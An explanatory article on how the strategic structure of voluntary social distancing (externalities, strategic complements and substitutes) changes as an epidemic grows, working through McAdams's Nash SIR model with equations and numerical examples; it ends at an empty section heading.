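# How the strategic structure of voluntary social distancing changes as an epidemic grows

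## Background: epidemics, distancing, externalities and strategic complements

Social distancing means reducing in-person contact to avoid catching or passing on an infection. Governments sometimes order it, but people also do it voluntarily, for example by skipping a party or working from home. Economists call the remaining contact "activity", so a person who distances more is less active. Economic epidemiology studies these choices together with the spread of disease, because infection gives people a reason to keep apart, and keeping apart changes how many of them become infected.

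One person's distancing affects other people in two ways. It lowers their risk of infection, because one fewer person around them might be carrying the disease. This is the health spillover. They also lose contact with a colleague, customer or friend, which is the economic spillover. McAdams (2020), in *Nash SIR*, included both in one epidemic model and ended with the remark that the strategic structure of distancing changes as the infection spreads. This remark draws on the mathematics of epidemics and on game theory.

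### How an epidemic grows and ends

Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, showed that an epidemic can stop long before it runs out of people to infect. The version of their theory with constant rates is now known as the SIR model. *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics* (Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi, 2026) still treats it as the basis for a large family of later models.

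At any time each person is susceptible (never infected, and able to catch the disease), infected, or recovered and immune. Write *S*, *I* and *R* for the shares of the population in each state, which add up to one. The share *I* is the prevalence of the infection. Three equations describe how the shares change:

$$S'(t) = -\beta S(t) I(t)$$

$$I'(t) = \beta S(t) I(t) - \gamma I(t)$$

$$R'(t) = \gamma I(t)$$

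The transmission rate β is the number of contacts a person has per day that are close enough to pass the infection on. If people meet at random, a share *I* of those contacts is with infected people, so a susceptible person runs a risk of βI per day. Multiplying this risk by the susceptible share *S* gives the flow of new infections, βSI. Infected people recover at rate γ, so an infection lasts 1/γ days on average.

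Put the two rates together and you get the basic reproduction number, R₀ = β/γ, which is the number of people one infected person would infect if everyone else were susceptible. (Despite the letter, it has nothing to do with the recovered share *R*.) As Huang and Morris (2025), in *Infectious Disease Modeling*, point out, the second equation is easier to read in terms of this number:

$$I'(t) = \gamma I(t)\,\bigl(R_0 S(t) - 1\bigr)$$

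Prevalence rises while R₀S is above one and falls once R₀S is below one. It peaks when the susceptible share has dropped to 1/R₀, or equivalently when a share 1 − 1/R₀ has been infected, which is the herd immunity threshold. Beyond this threshold, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, even if nobody takes precautions.

Take a disease with β = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 per day. Infections last ten days and R₀ is 2. At the start prevalence grows by about 10% a day and doubles every week. It peaks when half the population has been infected, at which point about 15% are infected at once. New infections do not stop there, because those 15% are still passing the disease on, only at a declining rate. Huang and Morris give the equation for the share *s* that is never infected, which for an epidemic starting from a handful of cases is

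$$s = e^{-R_0(1-s)}$$

With R₀ = 2 the solution is about 0.2, so about 80% of people catch the disease and 20% escape it without ever having been immune. Herd immunity requires only 50% to be immune. This gap is one reason distancing can do lasting good even when it does not eliminate the disease, because slowing the spread around the peak reduces the number of people infected after the threshold.

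The SIR model makes the strong simplifying assumptions that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the population is large enough for luck to average out, and immunity lasts. The most important assumption for studying voluntary distancing is that β never changes, so the biology and the starting point determine the whole course of the epidemic. But people do change their contacts when they see infections rising, and the effect can be enormous. McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, recounts a 2005 simulation by Del Valle and colleagues of a smallpox attack on a population of one million. With no intervention and no change in behaviour, more than 966,000 people caught the disease. When people quickly took up habits that cut transmission by 90%, 306 did. Del Valle and colleagues fixed that response in advance and did not examine whether each person would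 have wanted to keep it up as cases fell, which requires a theory of what people choose.

### Going out or staying home as a game

Game theory studies strategic interactions, which the textbook publisher CORE Econ defines as situations where people know that how well they do depends on others' choices as well as their own. An epidemic is a game with so many players that no single one noticeably changes the size of the crowd or the course of the infection. Each player can therefore take what the others do as given and choose what is best for themselves.

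Suppose everyone must decide whether to go out today. Staying home is worth 0. Going out is worth 6 for the outing itself, less the expected harm from infection, which is 10 if everybody else is out and shrinks in proportion as others stay home. If a share *x* of the others stay home, going out is worth

$$6 - 10(1-x)$$

A person's best response is the choice with the higher payoff, given what others do. Going out is worth −4 when nobody else stays home, so the best response is to stay home, but it is worth 3 when 70% stay home, so the best response is then to go out.

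In a Nash equilibrium, everyone is playing a best response, so nobody gains by switching alone. Here that happens when exactly 40% stay home, because going out is then worth 0, the same as staying in. If fewer people stayed home, going out would be too risky and some of those outside would go back in, while if more stayed home, some would go out.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever others do. Going out would be one if infection were rarer, so that the harm with everyone out was 4 instead of 10, because going out would then always be worth at least 2. It is also dominant at any prevalence for people who know they have recovered and are immune, so in *Nash SIR*, McAdams has them go out as usual throughout the epidemic.

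An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. With the original numbers, if 70% stayed home instead of 40%, the remaining 30% would each enjoy an outing worth 3, and those at home would be no worse off. This would not last, because everyone at home would then prefer to go out. People deciding for themselves consider their own risk but not the risk they add for others.

### Two questions about other people's choices

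The gap between 40% and 70% comes from an externality, the effect of one person's choice on other people's payoffs. An externality is positive if it helps them and negative if it harms them. Distancing has a positive externality in the example because each person who stays home makes the outing safer for those who go.

One person's distancing also affects other people's inclination to distance. In the example it weakens that inclination, because the gain from staying home, 10(1 − *x*) − 6, falls as more of the others stay home. Such choices are called strategic substitutes. Choices are strategic complements when more distancing by others raises one's own gain from distancing. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper on competition between firms that appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1985. Their test was whether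 more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, meaning the extra profit they would get from being slightly more aggressive themselves, rather than their total profit. They also found that the kind of action does not determine the answer, since competition in quantities can produce either relation, depending on the shape of demand. Likewise, there is no reason to expect distancing always to be of one type.

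Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, state the separation most clearly. They call externalities spillovers and place them at the level of payoffs, while complementarity belongs to the level of strategies. Let *V*(*dᵢ*, *d*) be the payoff of a person who distances by *dᵢ* when everyone else distances by *d*. The sign of the externality is the sign of a first derivative, and the strategic relation is the sign of a cross derivative:

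$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial d} > 0 \;\text{: positive externality} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial d_i\,\partial d} > 0 \;\text{: strategic complements}$$

With the signs reversed, the externality is negative and the choices are strategic substitutes. The cross derivative distinguishes complements from substitutes because it measures how a person's marginal gain from distancing changes when others distance more. Each person distances up to the point where a little more would bring no further gain, so if the marginal gain rises, the best response rises too.

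Cooper and John show that an equilibrium with an externality is inefficient, and the sign of the externality indicates whether people are doing too little or too much. The strategic relation determines how others respond when some people change their behaviour. Under complements, others move in the same direction and the total response grows; under substitutes, they partly offset the change. Several symmetric equilibria are possible only under complements, and only if a person's best response somewhere rises at least one for one with what the others do.

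A card club in a town with no infection is such a case. Going costs each member 3 in time and fares, and the company is worth 8 if all the others come and proportionally less if some stay away. Staying home has a negative externality here, because each absence harms those who go. It also makes other members less keen to go, so the choices are complements. Everyone going is an equilibrium, worth 5 to each member. Everyone staying home, worth 0, is also an equilibrium, because a member who went alone would bear the cost of 3 and have no company.

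The sign of an externality doesn't determine whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements, although the infection example pairs positive externalities with substitutes and the card club pairs negative ones with complements. Potters and Suetens (2009), in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*, tested all four combinations in the laboratory, keeping the equilibrium and the best joint outcome equally far apart in each game. Subjects played repeatedly in fixed pairs and cooperated significantly more under complements. This fits the idea that a partner who responds in self-interest will partly follow a cooperative move under complements but move the opposite way under substitutes. The experiment shows that the strategic relation can affect cooperation when the sign of the externality is held fixed, but it provides little direct evidence about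 a city of strangers, where nobody responds to one particular person.

All four combinations also occur in everyday life. The vaccination example below is based on the point in McAdams's review that a vaccine's benefit vanishes as a disease nears eradication. Potters and Suetens mention team production and conspicuous consumption, and CORE Econ uses traffic as an example of people ignoring the delay they cause.

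| | Strategic substitutes | Strategic complements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Positive externality** | Getting vaccinated: it protects others, who then have less need of the vaccine | Working hard on a team task in which each part is useless without the rest: it helps the others and makes their own effort worth more |
| **Negative externality** | Driving to work at rush hour: it slows other drivers, some of whom then take the train | Buying a showy car: it makes the neighbours' cars look shabby, and they want a better one |

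The sign of the externality also depends on which choice is being described. If distancing helps others, then activity, its opposite, harms them. Potters and Suetens point out that relabelling an action as its reverse can turn a positive externality into a negative one without changing anybody's incentives. The strategic relation stays the same, because both people's choices change sign and the two minus signs cancel. This explains why the two works by McAdams seem to contradict each other even though they describe the same game. *Nash SIR* describes the usual models of the time as an activity game with negative externalities and strategic substitutes, while the review attributes positive externalities and strategic substitutes to the social-distancing game.

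Distancing in a real epidemic combines features of the outing and the card club. Other people on the street are a source of infection and also, often, the reason for going there. How much each of these matters depends on how many of those people are infected, and prevalence can rise from almost nothing to a large share of the population within months. As it rises, one person's distancing may switch from harming others to helping them, and from encouraging others to distance to discouraging them. It is not obvious that either change must happen, or that both must happen at the same prevalence.

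## The distancing game at one moment of an epidemic

In *Nash SIR*, distancing switches from harming others to helping them at exactly the point where it changes from a strategic complement to a strategic substitute. McAdams does not state this, but it follows from the paper's equations with a little algebra. The result depends mostly on the assumptions about who spreads the disease and who provides company.

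### Five health states and what people know

McAdams splits the infected and recovered people of the SIR model by whether they have had symptoms, which makes five states:

- *S*: susceptible
- *C*: infected without symptoms (the *C* is for "carriage")
- *I*: sick
- *R*_C: recovered without ever having been sick
- *R*_I: recovered from sickness

As before, each letter also stands for the share of the population in that state. The letter *I* now covers only the sick, so prevalence is *C* + *I*.

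Every infection starts without symptoms. The infected person then either falls sick, at rate σ, or recovers, at rate γ, so a share σ/(σ + γ) of infections lead to sickness. Sick people also recover at rate γ, and everyone who recovers is immune. The epidemic ends on a known date, when a vaccine stops all transmission.

Sick people isolate automatically, so all transmission comes from people without symptoms, who don't know they are infected. People know the course of the epidemic and whether they are or have been sick, but nothing else about their own health. Someone who has never had symptoms could be susceptible (*S*), infected (*C*) or recovered without noticing (*R*_C). These not-yet-sick people make up a share *N* = *S* + *C* + *R*_C of the population. If 100 people have never had symptoms, and 70 of them are susceptible, 5 are infected and 25 have recovered, each can work out that their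 chance of still being susceptible is *S*/*N*, or 70%. The 30 who aren't susceptible have nothing to gain from avoiding infection, but they can't tell, so they take the same precautions.

Only people who have not yet been sick have a real decision to make, because the sick stay home anyway and people who have recovered go out as usual.

A person who distances by *d*, a number between 0 and 1, avoids a share α*d* of their meetings. The constant α is the largest share a person can avoid, so if α is 0.8, someone who distances fully avoids four fifths of their meetings. A meeting takes place only if neither person avoids it, so when all the not-yet-sick distance by *d*_N, a share (1 − α*d*_N)² of the meetings between them remains. If each of them avoids half of their meetings, new infections therefore fall to a quarter.

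### What going out is worth

A well person who distances by *d* receives, per unit of time, the benefit

$$a_0 + a_1(1-\alpha d) + a_2(1-\alpha d)A$$

Here *a*₀ is the value of what a well person can do at home. The value of going out even if nobody else does, for example to take a walk, is *a*₁. The last term contains the social benefits of activity, and *a*₂ is their value when everybody else is out. They shrink in proportion to *A*, the average availability of other people:

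$$A = (1-\alpha d_N)N + R_I$$

People who have not yet been sick are available to the extent that they do not distance, people who have recovered are fully available, and the sick are not available at all. A good restaurant delivery service or better software for working together online would raise *a*₀ and lower *a*₂.

Socializing, like infection, requires two people. If nobody is sick and everyone goes out half as much, each person keeps half of the benefit *a*₁ but only a quarter of the benefit *a*₂, because they are out half as much and find half as many others there. McAdams calculates the total loss for the population as *a*₀*I* + *a*₁(1 − *A*) + *a*₂(1 − *A*²), where the last *A* is squared for the same reason.

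The harm of infection, *H*, is how much worse off a susceptible person expects to be from now on if infected now. Nobody dies in this model, and sick people lose all the benefits above until they recover, so the model can represent a severe disease only with a large *a*₀.

### The gain and the cost of distancing

Suppose the other not-yet-sick people distance by *d*_N. Someone who goes out as usual then meets infected people at rate β(1 − α*d*_N)*C*. This matters only if that person is still susceptible, which has probability *S*/*N*, and in that case infection costs *H*. The expected harm is the product of all these. It is convenient to collect everything except the others' distancing in one quantity, the expected infection harm:

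$$X = \frac{\beta S C H}{N}$$

*X* is the harm per unit of time that a not-yet-sick person expects from full activity when all the other not-yet-sick are fully active too. Distancing a little more avoids a share α of whatever harm remains, so the marginal gain from distancing is

$$MG = \alpha(1-\alpha d_N)X$$

The marginal cost is the loss of outings and company:

$$MC = \alpha\bigl[a_1 + a_2\bigl((1-\alpha d_N)N + R_I\bigr)\bigr]$$

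The gain from distancing and the social benefit it gives up both fall as *d*_N rises, because when others distance there are fewer infected people to avoid and fewer people to meet. In models without social benefits of activity, *a*₂ is zero and only the gain falls, so distancing is always a strategic substitute. With social benefits, McAdams concludes that the game may have either substitutes or complements, depending on the state of the epidemic, but does not combine the two expressions.

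Subtracting one from the other shows which states lead to which. This step is worked out here from the paper's equations. The net marginal gain from distancing is

$$MG - MC = \alpha\bigl[(1-\alpha d_N)(X - a_2N) - a_1 - a_2R_I\bigr]$$

Other people's distancing now affects the net gain only by scaling the difference *X* − *a*₂*N*. If that difference is positive, more distancing by others lowers the net gain, so the choices are strategic substitutes. If it is negative, more distancing by others brings the scaled difference closer to zero and raises the net gain, so the choices are strategic complements.

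To find the externality, take the whole payoff of a not-yet-sick person who distances by *d*_i, including the expected harm from infection:

$$V(d_i,d_N) = a_0 + (1-\alpha d_i)\bigl[a_1 + a_2R_I - (1-\alpha d_N)(X - a_2N)\bigr]$$

This rises as others distance more if *X* is greater than *a*₂*N*, and falls if *X* is less than *a*₂*N*. Below the same threshold, distancing harms other not-yet-sick people and makes them more inclined to distance, while above it, distancing helps them and makes them less inclined to.

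The other not-yet-sick people bring both company and danger, in the same meetings. Being out among all of them gives a person company worth *a*₂*N* and expected infection harm of *X*. As long as *a*₂*N* is larger, a person is worse off when the others stay home and has less reason to go out. Both effects reverse once *X* is larger, so an outing becomes more attractive when the others stay home.

The previous section gave everyday cases of all four combinations of externality and strategic relation. Only two can arise here, because the payoff has a product form in which everything that others' distancing does for me is proportional to how much I go out. Some real effects don't have this form. If others' distancing keeps hospitals from filling up, it helps me even if I never leave the house, without changing what I gain from staying in. With such an effect, distancing could become helpful to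 others while it was still a strategic complement. McAdams also mentions crowding effects, such as essential workers' work becoming more valuable when colleagues are absent, but leaves them out. If these outweighed the pleasures of company, *a*₂ would be negative, and distancing would help others and be a strategic substitute at any prevalence.

Solving *X* > *a*₂*N* for the share of people infected without symptoms gives the threshold in terms of infection itself:

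$$C > \frac{a_2N^2}{\beta S H}$$

The threshold prevalence is lower for a disease that is more harmful or spreads more easily. Masks that halved β would double the threshold if *H* stayed the same.

### An example with numbers

Take *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 2 and α = 0.8, at an early stage when almost nobody has been sick, so that *N* is about 1 and *R*_I about 0. The net marginal gain from distancing is then

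$$0.8\,\bigl[(1-0.8d_N)(X-2) - 1\bigr]$$

To translate *X* into infections, let β be 0.4 per day and hold *H* at 500 for now. *H* could be 500 if, for instance, each day of sickness causes a harm of 100, sickness lasts ten days on average and half of all infections lead to it. *X* is then 200 times *C* while nearly everyone is still susceptible.

| Expected infection harm *X* | Infected without symptoms | Effect of distancing on others | What people choose | What would be best for them jointly |
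| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 2 | Below 1% | Harms them | No distancing | No distancing |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1% to 1.25% | Helps them | No distancing | No distancing |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.25% to 1.5% | Helps them | No distancing | Some distancing |
| 3 to 7 | 1.5% to 3.5% | Helps them | Some distancing | More distancing, and full distancing from 4.5 |
| Above 7 | Above 3.5% | Helps them | Full distancing | Full distancing |

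The threshold *a*₂*N* is 2. When *X* is only slightly above it, distancing does help others, but the help is too small to justify the lost outings even if everyone's interests count. To see where that changes, let *m* be the share of contacts that everyone keeps. Each person's payoff, above the *a*₀ they get at home, is

$$m - (X-2)m^2$$

which is highest at *m* = 1/(2(*X* − 2)). As long as *X* is below 2.5 this formula gives more than 1, so the best course for the group is to keep all contacts.

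At *X* = 2.8 the group would do better with some distancing. If nobody distances, each person gets 0.2 more than from staying at home, whereas if everyone cut their contacts to 62.5% of normal, each would get about 0.31 more. But nobody will distance, because when everyone else keeps their normal contacts, the net marginal gain from distancing is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.16. People who expected others to cut back would have even less reason to do so themselves.

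Voluntary distancing begins at *X* = 3. At *X* = 4 it settles at *d*_N = 0.625, so everyone keeps half their contacts. The net marginal gain is then 0.8 × (0.5 × 2 − 1) = 0, so each person is indifferent between going out and staying in, and their payoff is the same as if they stayed at home altogether. If everyone kept only a quarter of their contacts, each would be 0.125 better off.

The joint-interest column counts each person's own current risk, valued at *H*, but not the people whom those infected today will infect next week. The next section considers whether the later benefits of early distancing outweigh its burdens.

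### Why each moment has only one equilibrium

Strategic complements often go with several equilibria, as in the card club where either everyone comes or nobody does. McAdams proves that this cannot happen here. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, given the current health shares and the harm of infection, the distancing game at any moment has exactly one symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which all the not-yet-sick distance equally. In terms of *X*, nobody distances if *X* is at most *a*₁ + *a*₂(*N* + *R*_I). If *X* is high enough, everyone distances fully. In between, they distance by

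$$d_N^* = \frac{X - a_1 - a_2(N+R_I)}{\alpha\,(X - a_2N)}$$

Where the game has complements, the net marginal gain from distancing is negative whatever others do, because *X* − *a*₂*N* is negative and the other two terms, −*a*₁ and −*a*₂*R*_I, are never positive. Not distancing is therefore a dominant strategy. Where the game has substitutes, the net marginal gain falls steadily as others distance more, so it can cross zero only once.

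For example, let *X* be 1. A person who distances a little loses 1.6 per unit of distancing if everyone else goes out as usual, and 0.96 if everyone else distances fully. Others' distancing reduces this loss, which is enough for complementarity, but distancing is still not worthwhile.

McAdams motivates the paper with a positive feedback in which people who comply with public-health advice induce others to comply because there is less to go out for. In the model, this feedback cannot arise voluntarily at any given moment. Whenever people distance by choice, *X* is above *a*₂*N*, and one person's distancing makes the others less inclined to follow. Complementarity is present only when infection is too rare for anyone to distance. An order to stay home could still start the feedback, because each person's compliance reduces what others give up by staying home, but people would still prefer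 to go out.

The card club differs because members pay the fare even if nobody else comes. In the distancing game, an outing with nobody else around still has the value *a*₁, and it is safe because there is nobody to catch the disease from. If infected people knew their condition and went out regardless, going out would remain dangerous when cautious people stayed home, and each person who stayed home could give others more reason to do the same. *Equilibrium Social Activity during an Epidemic* (McAdams, Song and Zou, 2022) studies a model of this kind, in which several equilibria can exist at one moment.

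The model also assumes that the benefit of company is proportional to the number of people out. McAdams regards this as a simplification and suggests that the benefit may be concave, because people who cut back would still visit their closest friends. The argument holds if the first few companions matter most, because the net gain still changes sign only once. It can fail if the benefit requires a critical mass, as in an office that is useless until most of the staff are in.

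### Why there may still be several epidemics

Proposition 1 takes the harm of infection, *H*, as given, but *H* depends on what people expect to happen later. In an equilibrium epidemic, each person's behaviour is best for them given the whole course of infection and behaviour, and everyone's behaviour together produces that course. More than one such course may exist even if the equilibrium at each moment is unique.

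Neither a susceptible person nor someone who has recovered without noticing the infection knows which of the two they are, so they behave identically and give up the same outings. They differ only in that the susceptible person may still catch the disease. *H* is therefore the harm of being infected now rather than never, minus the harm a susceptible person can expect from being infected later.

Suppose that being infected at any time is 500 worse than never being infected. If people expect a large wave that will infect 60% of those still susceptible, avoiding infection today is worth only about 200, because most of them would catch it later anyway. If they expect the epidemic to fade, with a 10% chance of later infection, avoiding it today is worth about 450. In the earlier example, let 2% of the population be infected without symptoms and nearly everyone else be susceptible. If people expect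 the large wave, *X* is 1.6, nobody distances, and one person's distancing would harm the others. If they expect the epidemic to fade, *X* is 3.6, and they distance by about 0.47, which helps others. At the same prevalence, expectations about later infection can therefore determine whether one person's distancing helps or harms others.

Each expectation also tends to bring about the course it predicts, since carelessness feeds the wave and caution suppresses it. These numbers are not enough to show that both courses are equilibria, because expected and actual infections must match exactly at every date in an equilibrium. McAdams provides an algorithm for finding every equilibrium. It starts from a guess about the health shares on the day the vaccine arrives. Nobody is newly infected or distances after that day, which determines the harm of becoming infected on that day. Proposition 1 then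 determines how much people distance just before it, and the health shares and expected losses can be calculated backward step by step. The path is an equilibrium if it leads back to the true starting point of the epidemic; otherwise, the guess was wrong. Each guess yields at most one epidemic, but more than one guess may lead back to the same start.

*Nash SIR* states that several equilibrium epidemics are possible but does not work through an example. McAdams and colleagues later called its set of equilibria "quite complex" and moved to a simpler model without symptomless infection. Velasco, Chang and Martinez (2021) best illustrate the role of expectations in *Pandemics, Incentives, and Economic Policy*. In their model, as in *Nash SIR*, only people without symptoms spread the disease. People choose between working outside for higher pay and staying at home with a lower income. When the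 loss from dying is set at five times its benchmark value, the model has two equilibrium epidemics. In one, everybody works outside throughout. In the other, people spend some of their time at home, and infections and deaths are lower.

When the two possible courses of the epidemic diverge, going to work is no more dangerous on the careful course than on the careless one, because fewer people are out. People on the careful course still stay home because they expect the danger to pass and want to reach that point uninfected. The pay for working outside doesn't depend on how many others are there, so activity has no social benefits in this model. Complementarity between caution today and caution later can therefore produce several possible courses on its own.

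McAdams and colleagues prove that the equilibrium epidemic is unique without social benefits, in a model where infected people know they are infected and never recover. In *Social Distancing Equilibria in Games under Conventional SI Dynamics*, Olson and Reluga (2026) prove uniqueness when infection is permanent, the end date is fixed, and the protection from distancing is proportional to its cost. In their equilibrium, people behave normally until a certain date, then isolate completely until the end. Olson and Reluga credit Schnyder and colleagues with a proof for one version of the SIR model, but describe the general question of uniqueness as "still unresolved".

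### What happens as infection wanes

Under the heading "A changing game" in the concluding remarks of *Nash SIR*, McAdams observes that distancing has negative externalities very early on, when it brings little health benefit and substantial economic harm, and that this changes as infection becomes more common. McAdams adds that "the game can shift between having strategic substitutes and strategic complements". The algebra is consistent with both observations and shows that, for the not-yet-sick, the two changes happen together when *X* passes *a*₂*N*. Before that point, while infection is rare, distancing harms others and is a complement, and after it distancing helps others and is a substitute.

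The change reverses as infection wanes. *H* is bounded, because an infection can do no more harm than the loss of benefits during any sickness it causes. As *C* falls towards zero, *X* therefore falls towards zero too, while *a*₂*N* stays positive as long as some people have not been sick. *X* eventually drops below the threshold, and distancing again harms others and is a complement. In a mild epidemic *X* may never reach the threshold, in which case neither sign changes.

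A vaccine can interfere with this. In the review, McAdams points out that the harm of infection peaks just before a perfect vaccine arrives, because anyone who avoids infection until then avoids it for good. *X* can therefore stay above the threshold until the last day, even though prevalence is falling. Just before a perfect cure arrives, by contrast, *H* falls almost to zero because anyone infected will soon be well, and the signs can flip back while infection is still widespread.

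McAdams notes that the chance *S*/*N* that a person who is not yet sick is still susceptible may also rise or fall over time, although the number of susceptible people only falls. New infections lower this chance, but sickness raises it by removing infected people from the not-yet-sick group. With β = 0.4 and a sickness rate σ of 0.1 per day, it falls at first if nobody distances but rises from the beginning if everybody halves their contacts.

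Recovery also creates a group that only loses from others' distancing. People who have recovered from sickness know that they are immune, so they gain nothing from a lower risk of infection, and each loses *a*₂α*d*_N*N* in company. Their losses can outweigh the gains of the not-yet-sick. When everyone is still fully active, distancing by the not-yet-sick benefits other well people in total only if *X* is greater than *a*₂(*N* + *R*_I). Early in the epidemic, this threshold is the same as the one for the not-yet-sick alone, but the two diverge as people recover.

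The next table compares the start of the example with a late stage, when 40% of the population have recovered from sickness, 40% are still susceptible, and 20% have never had symptoms but are infected or already immune. It again holds *H* at 500 and ignores the few people who are sick at the time.

| Share infected without symptoms above which… | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| distancing helps other not-yet-sick people | 1% | 0.9% |
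| distancing helps other well people in total | 1% | 1.5% |
| not-yet-sick people start to distance | 1.5% | 2.25% |

People who have not yet been sick tolerate more infection late in the epidemic for two reasons. A third of them are no longer at risk, though they don't know which third, and recovered people provide company without risk of infection. The second reason applies even when the expected harm from infection is the same. At *X* = 4, people distance by 0.625 in the early stage but only by about 0.45 in the late stage. In the late stage, a recovered person loses about 0.43 of the pre-epidemic value of going out, which was 3, and gets nothing in return.

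Still, people distance voluntarily only when *X* is above *a*₁ + *a*₂(*N* + *R*_I), which is higher than the level at which distancing starts to help the other well people in total. So whenever some people distance by choice, a little more distancing would benefit the rest in total, even after subtracting the losses of the recovered. In this model, distancing that harms others on balance would occur only if people were ordered to distance or misjudged the risk.

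## Why early distancing can cost others without protecting them 

In the first weeks of an epidemic, few people would stay home by choice because their own risk is tiny. McAdams's concluding remark implies that ordering them to stay home may leave others worse off too, although governments usually justify such orders as protecting others. When infection is rare, contact with one more person adds almost nothing to anyone's risk, but a person who stays home immediately deprives others of company, business or shared work. Others are worse off on balance if that loss is larger than the reduction in their risk.

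### The balance on a single day

Suppose the transmission rate β is 0.3 per day, an infection does harm worth $50,000 to the person who catches it, and other people's company is worth $10 a day to each person. These numbers are only illustrative, although Bethune and Korinek, in *COVID-19 infection externalities*, put about the same value on the risk of dying from one COVID-19 infection. If 0.01% of the population is infected, a susceptible person who goes out among everyone else bears an expected harm per day of

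$$0.3 \times 0.0001 \times \$50{,}000 = \$1.50$$

If everyone else stayed home, this person would avoid the $1.50 and lose the $10. The two are equal when prevalence is

$$\frac{10}{0.3 \times 50{,}000} \approx 0.067\%$$

which is the threshold *X* = *a*₂*N* from the previous section, expressed in money. When 1% are infected, other people's activity costs each susceptible person $150 a day, and the $10 hardly matters.

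On the same figures, someone without symptoms in a city of a million people with 100 infected has about a one in 10,000 chance of being infected. By staying home for a day, that person prevents an average of 0.00003 infections among other people, which is worth $1.50 to them, but deprives them of company worth $10 in total.

If infections last ten days, prevalence grows by about 20% a day. At that rate, it takes about a month to reach the threshold from the first case in the city, but less than ten days from 0.01%. So distancing harms others for only a short period, during which nobody knows the prevalence well.

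The value of company is the least certain of these numbers, and the threshold is proportional to it. The threshold is 0.007% at $1 a day and 0.67% at $100 a day. The loss to others is immediate but not always large. A restaurant loses a cancelled dinner for good, but a hairdresser may get most of the missed customers back a month later, and some colleagues work together almost as well by video.

### Prevention or delay

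The main objection is that the $50,000 above counts only the first infection prevented, not the ones that would have followed. In the example R₀ is 3, so one infection today leads to three more, then nine, then 27, and someone who prevents the first also prevents the rest of that chain. McAdams opens *Nash SIR* by noting that early measures could be especially effective, at a time when people face little personal risk. This is consistent with the later remark about small health benefits only if today's risk is considered separately from the infections that follow.

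Bethune and Korinek estimate, in a model of COVID-19 in the United States, that people expect an infection to cost them about $80,000, while the cost to society is about $286,000. Part of the difference comes from the people whom an infected person goes on to infect. The rest comes from the stricter isolation that infected people would face under a planner, an imagined authority that chooses everyone's activity to minimise society's total losses. At $286,000 per infection, going out in the example harms others on balance above a prevalence of 0.012% instead of 0.067%. If the authorities cannot tell who is infected and have to restrict everybody, the social cost rises to $576,000 and the threshold falls to 0.006%, so going out at a prevalence of 0.01% would do so too.

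These two estimates assume that the government later contains the disease, so each chain soon ends. Without containment, most people in the chain would catch the disease from somebody else anyway, so preventing the first infection mainly changes when they catch it.

If everyone in the city stays home completely for ten days, starting when 0.01% are infected, prevalence falls, and by the end it is about a twentieth of what it would have been without distancing. When people go back to normal, it takes fifteen days of growth to make up the difference. The epidemic then runs its usual course fifteen days late and still infects about 94% of the population.

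The delay would also be fifteen days if the order came when 0.001% or 0.1% were infected. While nearly everyone is susceptible, a day at home lowers the later number of infections by the same proportion whenever it happens. This gives a planner who only wants to delay the epidemic a reason to wait, because the same order would delay it just as much a week later.

The value of the delay depends on whether a vaccine, a cure or better hospitals might arrive in the meantime. Suppose a perfect vaccine will take a year and a half on average to arrive. The chance that it arrives during the extra fifteen days, in time to stop the wave, is about 2.5%. It would then spare each person an expected loss of $47,000, so the delay is worth about $1,200 per person, compared with $100 of lost company over the ten days. On these numbers, distancing at 0.01% prevalence harms others while it lasts but benefits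 them over the whole epidemic. Without any such prospect, the fifteen days are worth almost nothing and others are left with the $100 loss.

A longer epidemic can also be harmful in itself. *Externality and Covid 19* makes this argument for elderly people with existing health conditions, who have to shelter until the population reaches herd immunity. Other people's caution may harm them by delaying herd immunity and making them shelter for longer. The argument assumes that they can shelter well and that no vaccine arrives first. If a vaccine is a few months away, slowing the epidemic protects them until it arrives.

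Distancing prevents infections for good if people keep it up until the virus is gone, and in that case an early start matters a great deal. Suppose people cut contacts enough that each infected person infects only half a person on average. The city's 100 infections then take about 92 days to fall to one. If the city waits until it has 1,000 infections, which takes less than twelve days, it needs 46 more days of distancing. The SIR equations don't capture this advantage because the infected share in them can shrink forever without reaching zero. A real outbreak ends when the last infected person recovers, although travellers can start another one.

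Milder distancing can also prevent infections without eliminating the virus, by keeping the epidemic from overshooting herd immunity. With R₀ = 3, herd immunity requires two thirds of people to be immune. If everyone cut their contacts by about a quarter until the epidemic had passed, about 67% would catch the disease instead of 94%, and no second wave would follow. The distancing would have to last many months, and starting it when 0.01% of people are infected rather than 0.1% would add weeks without reducing the final number of infections.

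Simulations of temporary restrictions support this. In *Model predictive control for optimal social distancing in a type SIR-switched model* (2021), a strong measure that cuts the reproduction number to 0.5 leads to a second wave after it ends. A weak measure that cuts it only to 1.9 lets the first wave overshoot the herd immunity threshold, leaving about 22% of people uninfected. A measure that holds the number at 1.42 avoids both problems, and infections stop at the threshold. Bootsma and Ferguson earlier found that a weaker intervention can produce a smaller epidemic than a stronger one, according to *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention* (2021).

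The same paper summarises work by Di Lauro and colleagues, who concluded that a single intervention should begin at a time that makes the peaks during and after it about equally high. If it starts too early, most people are still susceptible when it ends, and a large second peak follows.

Waiting for the right moment is risky, though. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020), a well-timed 28-day intervention cuts peak prevalence from about 30% of the population to under 15%. But prevalence quadruples in a week in this example, and an intervention that starts a week late hardly lowers the peak, especially if it was meant to suppress transmission completely. A government that is unsure how many people are infected has reason to start earlier than the calculated date, even if some of the distancing turns out to be premature.

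### When a planner would start

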